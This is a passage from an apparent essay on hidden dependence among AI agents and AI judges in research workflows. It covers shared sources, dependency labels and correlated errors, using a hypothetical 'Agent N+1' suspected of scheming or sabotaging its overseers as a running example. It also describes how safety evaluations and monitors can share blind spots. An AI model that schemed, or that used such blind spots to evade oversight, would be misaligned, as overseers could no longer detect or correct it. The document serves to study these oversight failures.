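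When only the links varied, just three of the twelve models responded strongly to them. GPT-5.5, for example, called the claim established in 4% of cases with one origin and 93% with two. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had done almost perfectly in the first test but now accepted most claims with only one origin, so they had apparently been reacting to how the origin was written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not one of the twelve, also responded strongly, with rates of 18% and 99%.

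This second test is probably more relevant to a research workflow, because results from weak experiments are rarely presented as guesses, and a figure that two reports share may come from a source that looks respectable.

Some models identified the shared origin when asked about it but did not account for it in their answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the single origin in 84 of the 100 cases but called the claim established in 98. In the first test, 79% of the wrong answers from the six models with the highest error rates explicitly cited agreement among several sources.

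Jiao and colleagues used Claude Opus to write the scenarios and GPT-5.5 to check them. Both are among the models that did best, so the results could depend on how the scenarios were made. When models from other companies wrote the scenarios, the exact percentages changed, but every commercial model stayed in the same group.

### How a correct judgment gets lost

To find out where the weaker models went wrong, Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini increasing amounts of help with 30 of the weak-origin scenarios. When they gave it the full citation graph, it still called the claim established in 22 cases. When they listed the origins, it did so in 6. When they gave it an explicit verdict on the claim's provenance, it made no mistakes. This model had trouble working out from the graph how far to trust the claim.

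A further problem in workflows is that one model often reads the sources and another sees only its summary. Asked directly, GPT-4o labelled 97 of the 100 weak-origin cases as weak or circular. But its written summaries usually left that judgment out, and when the next step received only the summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced this to 3, which were the cases it had labelled wrongly.

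A better labeller removed the remaining mistakes. Claude Opus labelled every case correctly, and four OpenAI models then answered using only its summary and label. They presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 controls (100 and 96 cases for each model). The results were the same whether the label was a data field or a fixed English sentence. But when Opus explained the provenance in its own words, without a separate label, the models accepted only 344 of the controls, because Opus sometimes added other doubts.

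This works because the answering models follow the label even when it is wrong. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly labelled 41 of the 100 weak-origin cases as having independent sources. Each of the four answering models then answered those 41 cases, and 159 of the 164 answers presented the claim as established.

A shared label therefore creates a new kind of dependence. If four models all follow it, their agreement provides no more evidence than the label alone, like the agreement of Goldman's guru and his followers. Checking a claim's provenance once and passing the verdict on can save a lot of work, but the verdict should then count only once when the outputs are combined, and people should check the labeller especially carefully.

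The label should also distinguish a claim with one good source from a claim with none, because one careful experiment is still evidence, even if ten papers that cite it don't provide ten times as much. In these experiments, the label had no option for a single real source that other pages repeat. Jiao and colleagues have since added the number of independent sources to the record.

The scenarios are synthetic, so the data can't show how often models mistake repetition for confirmation on the real web. Jiao and colleagues ran the models in June and July 2026, and several, including GPT-4o, were already old by then. Each handoff also involved only one claim, while a research report may contain dozens.

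The test was also easier than real work because every page showed which pages it cited. In practice, someone usually has to work out who copied whom. Links and quotations can show this directly, and publication dates can show who came first. Where these are missing, similar wording or shared mistakes may suggest copying, as they do in statistical methods for detecting it. But any of these clues can be absent or misleading, so the citation graph is an estimate.

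### Keeping the evidence attached to a claim

Claims also change as agents pass them on, which can hide a common origin. If one unsupported claim goes through two chains of agents and picks up different details in each, the results may look like separate findings. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) measured how much claims change in a single chain and whether attaching a record to them helps.

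The test claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and the available evidence was not enough to decide whether they were true. Each claim passed through five agents in turn. In the basic version, each agent received only the previous agent's text and wrote a short "verified" summary for the next, although it had nothing to verify the claim with. In the other version, each agent also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return these with the claim.

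Cao and Dou used five small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B). In some runs one model did all five stages, and in others each model did one. They used another model to compare the final text with the original claim:

| After five stages | One model, text only | One model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
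| Same meaning as the original claim | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Contradicts the original claim | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Average share of the text that is unsupported added detail | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

The record made a large difference, especially when the models were mixed. Without it, fewer than a third of the claims kept their meaning, and more than half of the final text was unsupported detail the agents had added.

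But it is unclear which part of the record helped. The models may have been more careful because they knew the claim was unsupported, or they may simply have copied the claim because they had to return it in its own labelled field instead of writing a free summary. Cao and Dou didn't test the parts of the record separately, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

The record itself didn't always stay intact. When one model did all the stages, it returned the whole record correctly at the last stage in 91.5% of cases. In the mixed chain, Mistral did so at the fourth stage in only 64.6% of cases. Granite then scored 99.9% at the fifth stage, but this score compares its output with the record it received, which may already have differed from the original.

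This method doesn't verify claims or stop agents from passing them on. A false, unsupported claim can reach the end of the chain unchanged, so readers have to take its status into account. Cao and Dou didn't test branching workflows, so their agents never had to compare the sources of two claims. In principle, a recombination step could use such records to find claims with the same source and count them together. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes with the full citation graph suggest that a model may need an explicit instruction to do this, or a program that does it automatically.

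Provenance records for the ten papers about Agent N+1 could show that two of them used the same experiment or interpretability technique. The records would be much less likely to show that all ten relied on the persona selection model if the agents had learned it in training and none of the papers cited it. Even complete records could lead back to ten different experiments whose results were reassuring only if the same unstated assumption was true.

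## Recording which assumptions each conclusion needs

Two reports can rely on the same assumption even if they share no sources. For example, one team might interview Agent N+1 about its goals while another trains smaller models and observes their behavior, but both might interpret their results using the persona selection model.

In the foreword to Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the former CIA official Douglas MacEachin asks how often a completely wrong forecast had sound logic but a false premise. He also asks how often that premise was itself a conclusion from the analysts' own model, and how often the analysts already had information that should have made them question it. To catch such a premise, people need a record of what must be true for each conclusion to hold.

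### Labels made of assumptions

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that records what each conclusion depends on, called a truth maintenance system. A separate program does the reasoning and supplies a justification for each conclusion, which lists the statements the conclusion follows from. The truth maintenance system then marks each statement as believed or not believed. If believed statements contradict one another, it traces their justifications back to the assumptions responsible and marks one of those assumptions as not believed.

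Doyle's "truth maintenance system" only makes sure that its beliefs fit the justifications it has. Doyle later cautioned that it doesn't maintain consistency of beliefs "in any important sense", so the name overstates what the system does.

Doyle's system also holds just one set of beliefs at a time, so it is awkward to ask what would survive if a particular assumption were false. This frustrated Johan de Kleer, who wrote programs that find faults in electronic circuits. There, each assumption is that some component works, and the program has to compare many combinations of them. His solution, which de Kleer (1986) set out in *An Assumption-based TMS*, was to give each statement a label listing the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. The label has to be:

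- **sound:** the statement follows from each set listed
- **complete:** any consistent set of assumptions that is enough to derive the statement contains one of the sets listed
- **minimal:** no set listed contains another
- **consistent:** no set listed leads to a contradiction.

Here are four imaginary findings, each of which supports the claim that Agent N+1 is not scheming:

| Finding | Assumptions it needs | Label |
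|---|---|---|
| A probe of the model's internal activity detects no hidden goal | A: the persona selection model holds<br>B: the probe is accurate | {A, B} |
| The model describes harmless goals in interviews | A, and C: the questions cover the situations that matter | {A, C} |
| Smaller models trained in the same way don't scheme | A, and D: size makes no difference | {A, D} |
| The model passes up a staged chance to sabotage its overseers | E: a scheming model would have taken the chance | {E} |

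Any one of these findings is enough to derive the claim, so the claim's label lists all four sets.

Some conclusions need several premises at once. De Kleer's system works out their labels like this:

1. Take one set from each premise's label and merge them. Do this for every possible combination.
2. Delete any merged set that contains another one, since its extra assumptions are unnecessary.
3. Delete any set that is known to lead to a contradiction.

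Suppose the conclusion "Agent N+1 is safe to deploy" needs two premises, that the model is not scheming and that it will follow instructions in unfamiliar situations. If the only support for the premise about instructions is the persona selection model, its label is {A}. Merging that label with the one for the premise about scheming gives {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D} and {A, E}. All four sets contain A, so the staged sabotage test can no longer keep the conclusion supported if the persona selection model fails.

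If someone shows that A is false, the system deletes every set containing A from every label. The claim that Agent N+1 is not scheming keeps {E}, but the conclusion that it is safe to deploy is left with an empty label. This means that nothing on record supports the conclusion, though it could still be true. You can also see what would be left without A before anyone shows that it is false, by ignoring the sets that contain it.

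### The fewest assumptions that have to fail

A defeating set is a set of assumptions that would leave a conclusion with no support if they all failed. It must contain at least one assumption from each set in the conclusion's label. The smallest defeating set is the one with the fewest assumptions.

If assumption A fails, the findings from the probe, the interviews and the smaller models are all lost, so {A} is their smallest defeating set. All three are also lost if B, C and D fail together, and every other defeating set contains one of these two. To lose the staged sabotage test's finding as well, E must also fail in either case.

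Safety engineers make the same calculation with fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine to cause a large one. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes the two main connections: an OR gate requires any one of several failures, and an AND gate requires all of them. In this example, a finding loses its support if any of its assumptions fails (OR), and the claim loses its support if every finding does (AND). A minimal cut set is a set of basic failures just sufficient to cause the large one, so the smallest defeating set is the smallest minimal cut set of this tree. Engineers call a cut set with one member a single point of failure.

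To see why this is more informative than the number of findings, suppose that A and E each have a 10% chance of being false, every other assumption has a 5% chance, and they fail independently:

| Findings | Size of smallest defeating set | Chance that all support is lost |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 1 | 14.5% |
| {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D} | 1 | 10.01% |
| Thirty findings that each need A and one assumption of their own | 1 | 10.00% |
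| {A, B}, {E} | 2 | 1.45% |
| {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D}, {E} | 2 | 1.00% |

Two findings that share no assumptions are much safer here than thirty that all need A. Treating the three findings that need A as independent would put the chance of losing all three at 0.3% (14.5% cubed), when it is really 10%.

The size of the smallest defeating set doesn't measure how likely a conclusion is to fail. A single assumption with a one in a thousand chance of failing, like the constancy of radioactive decay rates in the earlier example, is safer than A and E together, which have a 1% chance of both failing if they are independent. If E is false half the time when A is false, that chance rises to 5%. The size of the set also depends on how far people have traced the assumptions. If A and E both turn out to depend on a deeper assumption F, then F belongs in every label and is a single point of failure.

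Labels also treat assumptions as either true or false, but a probe can be somewhat inaccurate. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from work on safety cases, because these networks can represent such dependence with probabilities.

Mathematicians call defeating sets hitting sets. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona, 2016) surveys twenty algorithms for finding the minimal ones. It also describes their use in diagnosis, which Reiter developed in 1987. Each time a machine malfunctions, you list the components involved, and the minimal hitting sets of those lists are the possible explanations. The same method could help after a research failure. If the probe, the interviews and the smaller models all proved misleading, the minimal explanations would be either that A is false or that B, C and D are all false. The persona selection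 model would be the obvious thing to check first.

### What happened when agents used a dependency record

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) applied related ideas to AI agents that do office work. A program called MATRIX records the rules and facts an agent relied on, its decisions and tasks, the evidence that each task is complete, and a verdict on that evidence. It also records which of these depend on which. When a rule or fact changes, MATRIX follows the links, marks everything that relied on the old version as out of date, and issues replacement tasks.

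To test this, Salas used an invented case in which an agent had finished six tasks needed to approve a new supplier. A change to a privacy rule then affected the evidence required for one task. In each of three runs, MATRIX repeated only that task, while a comparison system without dependency links repeated all six. Both systems ended up with up-to-date work, so recording the dependencies saved effort but didn't make the result more accurate.

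The test supplied both the change and the dependencies. In real work, as Salas points out, a missing link could leave outdated work in place, and too many links would remove the saving. MATRIX also didn't search for findings that share an assumption. The experiment therefore supports the part of truth maintenance that handles withdrawn assumptions, but provides little evidence about whether labels can expose false confirmation.

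Another of the experiments shows that an agent can make a correct decision but give a wrong account of what it depends on. Agents had to choose an action after retrieving company documents, some of which were drafts or didn't apply. Over 15 runs, an agent that worked directly from the documents always chose the right action, but in six runs it cited documents that had no authority over the case. When MATRIX separately checked which documents applied in cases the model had flagged, it cited no such documents. This version made more model calls, so the extra checking may explain the improvement. A version that ran the check every time still cited irrelevant documents in two runs.

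Records can also keep details that summaries lose. Salas gave a model a long history containing two corrections and asked it to identify what the later correction affected. The model got the full answer in all 120 runs with the record, but in only 8 of 120 with a summary. However, the summaries were limited to 400 or 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the extract from the record had about 5,600. In a later test, the summary worked as well as the record.

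MATRIX can block a decision if a required type of document is missing. On cases that Salas had written, it stopped all 12 runs with missing documents and none of the 120 runs with complete ones. Salas then had separate AI agents assemble 30 sets of documents and other agents review them, without showing the reviewers the rule. MATRIX blocked all 23 sets that the reviewers considered incomplete, but it also blocked all seven that they considered complete. It had enforced the rule correctly, but the rule was wrong for the new cases. A truth maintenance system has the same limitation, because its labels are only as reliable as the justifications people and agents give it.

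### Getting assumptions written down

A simple habit is to state the assumption behind an inference as a separate claim. For example, "Agent N+1 passed up a chance to sabotage its overseers, so it is not scheming" depends on the unstated assumption that a scheming model would have taken the chance. Writing this assumption down lets reviewers dispute it without disputing the experiment, assign it its own probability, and check whether other findings depend on it.

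De Kleer recommended the same thing because deleting a justification directly could force the system to recalculate many labels. If the reasoning program might need to withdraw an inference, it should add an assumption to the inference's justification, representing the possibility that the inference is unsound. The program can then withdraw the inference by rejecting that assumption, without deleting the justification.

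Intelligence analysts use a more general exercise called the key assumptions check. In the version in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), analysts:

1. write down their current conclusion
2. list all the premises it needs, including unstated ones
3. challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold in all conditions
4. keep the premises that the conclusion can't do without, and consider what would show them to be false.

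The primer applies this to the sniper attacks that killed ten people around Washington in October 2002. The assumptions it lists include that the sniper acted alone and drove a white van. Both were reasonable guesses, but police eventually arrested two men in a blue car.

Comparing the lists of assumptions for the ten papers about Agent N+1 would be important. A reviewer checking one paper might find that it needs the persona selection model and reasonably accept that risk for one paper. The problem becomes obvious only when the same assumption appears on all ten lists.

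Software could show this automatically. A participant in the online discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues described prototypes they had built of an interface for supervising research agents. Each piece of work has a "contract" stating its hypothesis and what the agent will deliver, along with a script for replicating the results. The interface also shows which assumptions and datasets the pieces of work share, so if three use the same faulty dataset, the researcher can see that all three are affected. But the participant had not yet found a version useful enough to replace their usual way of working with agents.

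This is one person's experience, and the participant still thought that some of these features could work. But it suggests that the work of keeping such records is an obstacle. Researchers have to do that work on every project, even though it helps only when a shared assumption fails. It is much easier to justify for an overall safety assessment than for everyday experiments.

### When the labels are wrong or too long

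Labels can grow quickly. If a conclusion needs ten premises, each premise can rest on either of two sets of assumptions, and the premises share no assumptions, the conclusion's label can contain 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets. With twenty premises, it can contain over a million. De Kleer found his system practical even with a thousand assumptions, partly because most combinations in his problems were contradictory and could be ruled out early. Research assumptions probably contradict one another less often, so fewer combinations could be ruled out this way.

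A program can find the most worrying weaknesses without complete labels by switching off each assumption, then each pair of assumptions, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. With 200 assumptions, that takes 20,100 checks, which is easy for a computer. The checks find every defeating set with one or two members. Larger sets usually matter less, unless their members are likely to fail together.

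A harder problem is that one assumption may appear under two names. De Kleer's system treats statements as symbols and can't detect when two mean the same thing, so he left it to the reasoning program to give them one entry. Suppose the paper on the probe assumes that "the assistant persona governs behaviour", while the papers on interviews and smaller models assume that "the model acts in character". If the record lists these separately, the smallest defeating set appears to have two members. If each has a 10% chance of failing, someone who treats them as independent would calculate a 1% chance of losing both instead of 10%.

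A shared, numbered list of assumptions would help prevent duplicates if agents had to search it before adding anything new. A model could also check for duplicates by asking, for each pair of assumptions, whether one could be true and the other false. Assumptions will often overlap without being identical, and the record should then list the part they share as a separate assumption. When it is unclear whether two assumptions are the same, merging them is usually safer for a safety assessment, because wrongly merging them makes the evidence look weaker than it is, while wrongly keeping them apart can make it look much stronger.

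The most serious weakness is that nobody can list an assumption they haven't noticed. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg. The crew had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in another mode, in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. The autopilot worked as designed, but its safety depended on the assumption that the pilots knew which mode it was in. Testing it against its specification would not have revealed that assumption.

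If none of the ten papers listed the persona selection model, their labels might have nothing in common. The smallest defeating set would then appear to have ten members, making the evidence look very robust. This could be worse than having no record, because a reader might take the separate labels as proof that someone had checked for dependence.

For each paper, a reviewer could ask how the experiment might have given the same result if Agent N+1 were scheming. This may help more than asking "What are you assuming?" because it is more specific. Every plausible answer identifies something the paper needs to rule out or assume. Someone other than the author should answer, preferably someone with a different background, since another copy of Agent N may overlook the same possibilities.

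The record can also allow for assumptions that nobody finds. Suppose every paper by copies of Agent N includes a placeholder assumption, U, which means "nothing that these copies all take for granted is false in a way that undermines this result". The smallest defeating set is then {U}, no matter how many papers the copies write. Only a finding that doesn't need U, perhaps from people using a different method, can enlarge that set. The probability that U is false is hard to estimate, but leaving U out of the record amounts to treating that probability as zero.

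## Testing for dependence by changing the workflow

You can test whether several verdicts depend on the same thing by changing it, running the workflow again and seeing which verdicts change together. This can sometimes reveal dependence that a list of assumptions or a log of sources misses, since the list contains only what someone has noticed and the log only what the software recorded.

AI judges suit such experiments better than people do. You can give a model the same input again with one sentence changed, whereas a human reviewer can't forget a paper and judge it afresh. Each version needs many runs, because a model's verdict can vary even when nothing has changed.

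### Denying an assumption

Suppose a developer suspects that several findings about Agent N+1 depend on the persona selection model. The developer can tell the judge to suppose that this account is false and ask for its verdicts again. In this invented example, the judge starts from even odds each time and gives the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, averaged over 20 runs:

| Finding | Original verdict | Supposing the persona selection model is false | Supposing an irrelevant claim is false |
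|---|---|---|---|
| A probe detects no hidden goal | 92% | 61% | 90% |
| The model describes harmless goals in interviews | 90% | 52% | 89% |
| Smaller models trained in the same way don't scheme | 88% | 57% | 86% |
| The model passes up a staged chance of sabotage | 85% | 83% | 84% |

Without the persona selection model, the verdicts on the probe, the interviews and the smaller models all fall, while the verdict on the staged sabotage test barely moves. The verdict on the interviews falls nearly to 50%, the level that would mean, starting from even odds, that they were no evidence at all.

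The last column is a control. A model may lower its verdict just because someone has asked it to doubt something, so the developer also asks it to suppose that the papers are wrong about an irrelevant detail, such as the make of the computer chips. Here that request lowers the verdict by only a point or two.

A verdict that stays the same is harder to interpret. The judge may fail to detect its own reliance on the assumption, or may reason poorly from a premise it treats as false. The test also measures only the judge's prediction of what would follow if the assumption failed. Someone also has to suspect an assumption before they can deny it.

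### Planting an error or removing a source

Planting an error can reveal a blind spot that the judges share, even if nobody can yet name the assumption behind it. For example, researchers could train a model to scheme and then try the methods of all ten papers on it. If nine of the methods found nothing wrong, those nine would share a blind spot. If all ten caught the model, the result would be less informative, because a model deliberately trained to scheme may be easier to catch than one that learned to scheme by itself.

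Planted errors can also show where in a workflow checking works best. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar put false facts into the first stage of a chain of agents. Later stages turned the facts into calculations and then into prose. An error had a 24.6% probability of escaping detection at the first handoff and a 48.3% probability at the second. By the end, two branches of a workflow could contain the same false fact in forms that look unrelated.

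A tester can plant the error in the plan itself. In *WorkflowPerturb*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) made 44,757 damaged versions of 4,973 good workflows, for example by leaving out steps, to test how automatic scores respond. If several scoring methods missed the same kind of damage, their agreement about a real workflow would be weaker evidence.

To test whether two reports depend on one experiment, you can remove its results from the material the agents read and have them write the reports again. If the same figure disappears from both, both depended on that experiment. If neither report changes, the agents may have found the figure somewhere else. In the earlier example of the shared experiment log, removing only the review article might have no effect if the agent that read it could also find the company summary. Even removing every copy of the figure might not be enough if the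 model had learned it in training.

### Judging again without the earlier verdicts

Testing whether one judge follows another is easier, because you only have to hide the earlier verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the prompt, the researchers also told the models that the text was a revision and gave a supposed earlier score. They had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text's quality.

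Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.7 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.4 points and 14 percentage points. In closer tests, mainly on GPT-4.1, the presence of an earlier score made much more difference than its value.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used a company's human-labelled classification data. When the judge saw a wrong earlier label, it changed 10% of its correct judgments to that label, and the label blocked 48% of error corrections. Warning the judge to disregard the earlier information improved accuracy on these data. Where the researchers tried to reduce the effect on scores, neither this warning nor asking for step-by-step reasoning worked. A judge who believes an earlier score is genuine has some reason to take it into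 account, but anyone who then combines the two verdicts as if they were independent partly counts the first one twice.

When many agents judge in turn, small influences can build up. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents choose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. For each of 13 models, they ran one group of 1,440 agents that could not see one another's choices, and 16 separate groups of 720 agents that saw a running count of recommendations.

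When agents saw the counts and the songs were in random order, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later ones better than the songs' popularity in the independent group did. This was true for 12 of the 13 models, and for all 13 when the most recommended songs came first. By one measure, seeing the counts changed the models' choices four to nine times as much as it had changed people's in a similar experiment published in 2006, although the songs and tasks were different. The experiment measures how much agents follow one another. It can't show whether this makes them wrong, because taste in songs has no right answer.

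Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models followed the counts less. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports a different pattern for agents that decide in sequence. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The paper attributes this to later agents accepting the first decision. Large models might also make the same mistakes separately. Hiding the first decision from later agents would help distinguish these explanations.

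### Splitting the task afresh

Judges can also inherit a mistake from whoever planned the work. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, include a planner's premise among the things that can reduce several reviewers' judgments to a single piece of evidence. Suppose a planner divides the question about Agent N+1 into what its persona wants, how stable that persona is and how it behaves under pressure. Every subtask then assumes the persona selection model is true, and nobody asks a judge to check that assumption.

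To test whether the outputs share an assumption that came from the plan, someone who hasn't seen the plan can divide the task again and have other agents carry out the new subtasks. Like planting an error, this can expose an assumption that nobody suspected. If the conclusion changes, comparing the two plans may show why, although the new plan could just be worse. If the conclusion stays the same, both planners may have made the same assumption, which is especially likely if one is a copy of the other.

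Asking the original agents to plan again probably isn't enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover. In 68 of these runs (72%), evidence against the mistaken belief or action was available before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again, but no response fully removed the mistake. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

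### Checking every step against other models

In *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) note that systems that split up a task often assume each subtask's output is reliable and conditionally independent of the others given the outputs it builds on. These assumptions often fail in practice because nobody has the correct answers while the work is under way, so agents can build on mistakes or contradict one another.

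Their method, SeqCV, works like this:

1. Carry out the subtasks one at a time, giving each agent all the responses accepted so far.
2. After an agent writes a short piece of text, check whether several different models consistently support it.
3. If they do, accept the text and continue. If they don't, discard it and break the subtask into smaller ones.

SeqCV improved accuracy by up to 30% over existing systems on reasoning and coordination tasks. Although it runs subtasks in sequence, it also had higher effective throughput than parallel systems because agents didn't have to correct the same problem repeatedly.

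SeqCV's weakness is that it relies on agreement among models, which can catch a mistake that one model makes but not one that they all make, as Kohli's nine judges sometimes did. SeqCV would treat such a mistake as verified and carry it into every later subtask. If all the models' outputs assumed the persona selection model, that assumption could pass every check. The improvement in accuracy suggests that many errors in these tasks are not shared, but the errors that remain may be mostly shared.

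### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The protection SeqCV gives depends on how much the models' mistakes differ. Software engineers faced the same question with N-version programming, in which separate people or teams write programs from one specification and a computer takes the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

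Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar data justified launching an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

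Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs made at least two programs fail, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent, and two of those inputs made eight fail. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results when the computer rounded the numbers.

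Extra versions still helped a great deal. According to the published failure counts, a single program failed on an average of 702 of the million inputs, and a majority vote of three would have failed on about 37, making failures 19 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input, making failures over 600 times rarer.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that the experiment had used a casual development process and too little testing. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

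Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also noted that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. A later group that included one of the critics analysed 20 programs that NASA had commissioned and also rejected independence. The developers of those programs had used a method closely related to the one the critics preferred.

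Knight and Leveson seem to have been right to reject the assumption of independence, which was all they claimed to have tested. It is less clear how far a better process can reduce dependence. Two decades later, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the correlation of faults as a debatable topic.

Experiments may be unable to show whether very reliable programs fail independently. If two programs each fail on one in 100,000 inputs and their failures are independent, they fail together on one in 10 billion, so checking this would take tens of billions of tests. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the levels of reliability that life-critical software needs.

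### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their programmers never influence one another. Let *d*(*x*) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input *x*, which measures how difficult that input is. Two separately written programs both fail on *x* with probability *d*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

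$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[d^2] = (E[d])^2 + \text{Var}(d)$$

Independence would give only (*E*[*d*])². The variance of *d* is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose half the inputs are easy and half are hard, and each program has a 2% chance of failing on an easy input and an 18% chance of failing on a hard one. Each program fails 10% of the time overall, so if their failures were independent, two programs would both fail 1% of the time. In fact they both fail on 0.04% of easy inputs and 3.24% of hard ones, or 1.64% overall.

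Extra versions can even make the result less reliable. If most programmers get a particular input wrong, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong on that input than a single program is. Eckhardt and Lee therefore gave a condition for when several versions are better than one.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this model in 1989. Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that all the programs come from the same development process, which finds the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller considered what happens if you force two teams to use different methods, A and B, with difficulties *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub>:

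$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[d_A]\,E[d_B] + \text{Cov}(d_A, d_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose method A has the failure rates above, while method B fails on 18% of the inputs that are easy for A and 2% of those that are hard for A. Each method still fails 10% of the time overall, but both fail together only 0.36% of the time on either kind of input. This is lower than the 1% expected if they failed independently, and less than a quarter of the rate for two programs written with method A.

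Forced diversity doesn't help if the same inputs are hard for both methods, and a method can be too inaccurate to be worth adding. If method B failed on 30% of inputs regardless of difficulty, a program written with A and one written with B would fail together on 3% of inputs, which is more often than two programs written with A. The ideal second method is accurate and works best where the first is weakest.

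### Which differences matter among AI judges

Kohli found that changes to prompts or randomness barely altered the correlation between judges. This is hard to reconcile with some developers' view that small changes are enough to make errors independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for example, assumes in its main reliability calculation that calls to one model with different random seeds have independent errors.

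In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the effect of changing one agent's model. Two agents worked in sequence on retail and financial tasks, and a program scored their work. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B, while the second used the same model, a smaller Mistral model or a Gemma model from Google. Each version had 6,000 tasks.

When both agents used the same model, they failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of the tasks. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. When at least one agent failed, both did 90.0% of the time. Using Gemma for the second agent lowered this share to 79.5% and the error correlation from 0.92 to 0.82. By the earlier formula, two agents with the same model are equivalent to 1.04 independent agents, and using Gemma for one raises this only to 1.10.

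The second agent may have inherited some of these shared failures from the first. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern when agents worked separately. In that experiment, the share of failures in common fell from 83% with the same model to 64% with Gemma. A pair of agents whose models never changed showed no significant difference between versions, which suggests that the change of model caused the drop.

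Once the models were different, also choosing a different company made no reliable difference. The two replacements, Gemma and the smaller Mistral model, did not clearly differ on a measure that allows for different failure rates. The Mistral model appeared to share fewer failures with the first agent only because it failed more often on its own. All three models are fairly small, and the tasks had answers that a program could check, so the exact correlations may not apply to judgments about research.

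Changing what the judges read addresses a different source of dependence. He and Yu count the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to get an action approved, which is similar to the size of the smallest defeating set. If three different models read one corrupted data feed, the number is one. If three copies of one model read separate feeds and any two can approve an action, the number is two. This second figure counts only faults in the evidence, since a fault in the model could still mislead all three copies. He and Yu also prove that adding reviewers without requiring more approvals can't increase this minimum. These are mathematical results and simulations, so they don't show how often each kind of fault misleads real judges.

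There is less direct evidence about the effect of changing the training data. Developers rarely publish enough detail to compare models' data, and models from different companies may share much of their training text. Kim and colleagues' finding about shared base architectures doesn't isolate the effect of the data. To do that, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on different data and measure their shared errors.

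Changing the method of checking, such as by having Lean check a proof, can make a larger difference than using another model. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends rule-based checks and human review, as well as AI judges with different training. No rule can determine whether Agent N+1 is scheming, but the staged sabotage test could still fail for different reasons than the interviews. Safety engineers apply the same principle when they support a claim with different lines of argument, called diverse argument legs.

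People probably share fewer errors with models than models share with one another, although Kohli's comparison of human and model panels favoured people. Human reviewers who read the models' verdicts first may follow them and lose some of that advantage, so it is safer for reviewers to record their own verdicts before seeing any others.

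## Combining verdicts when dependence is known, bounded or unknown

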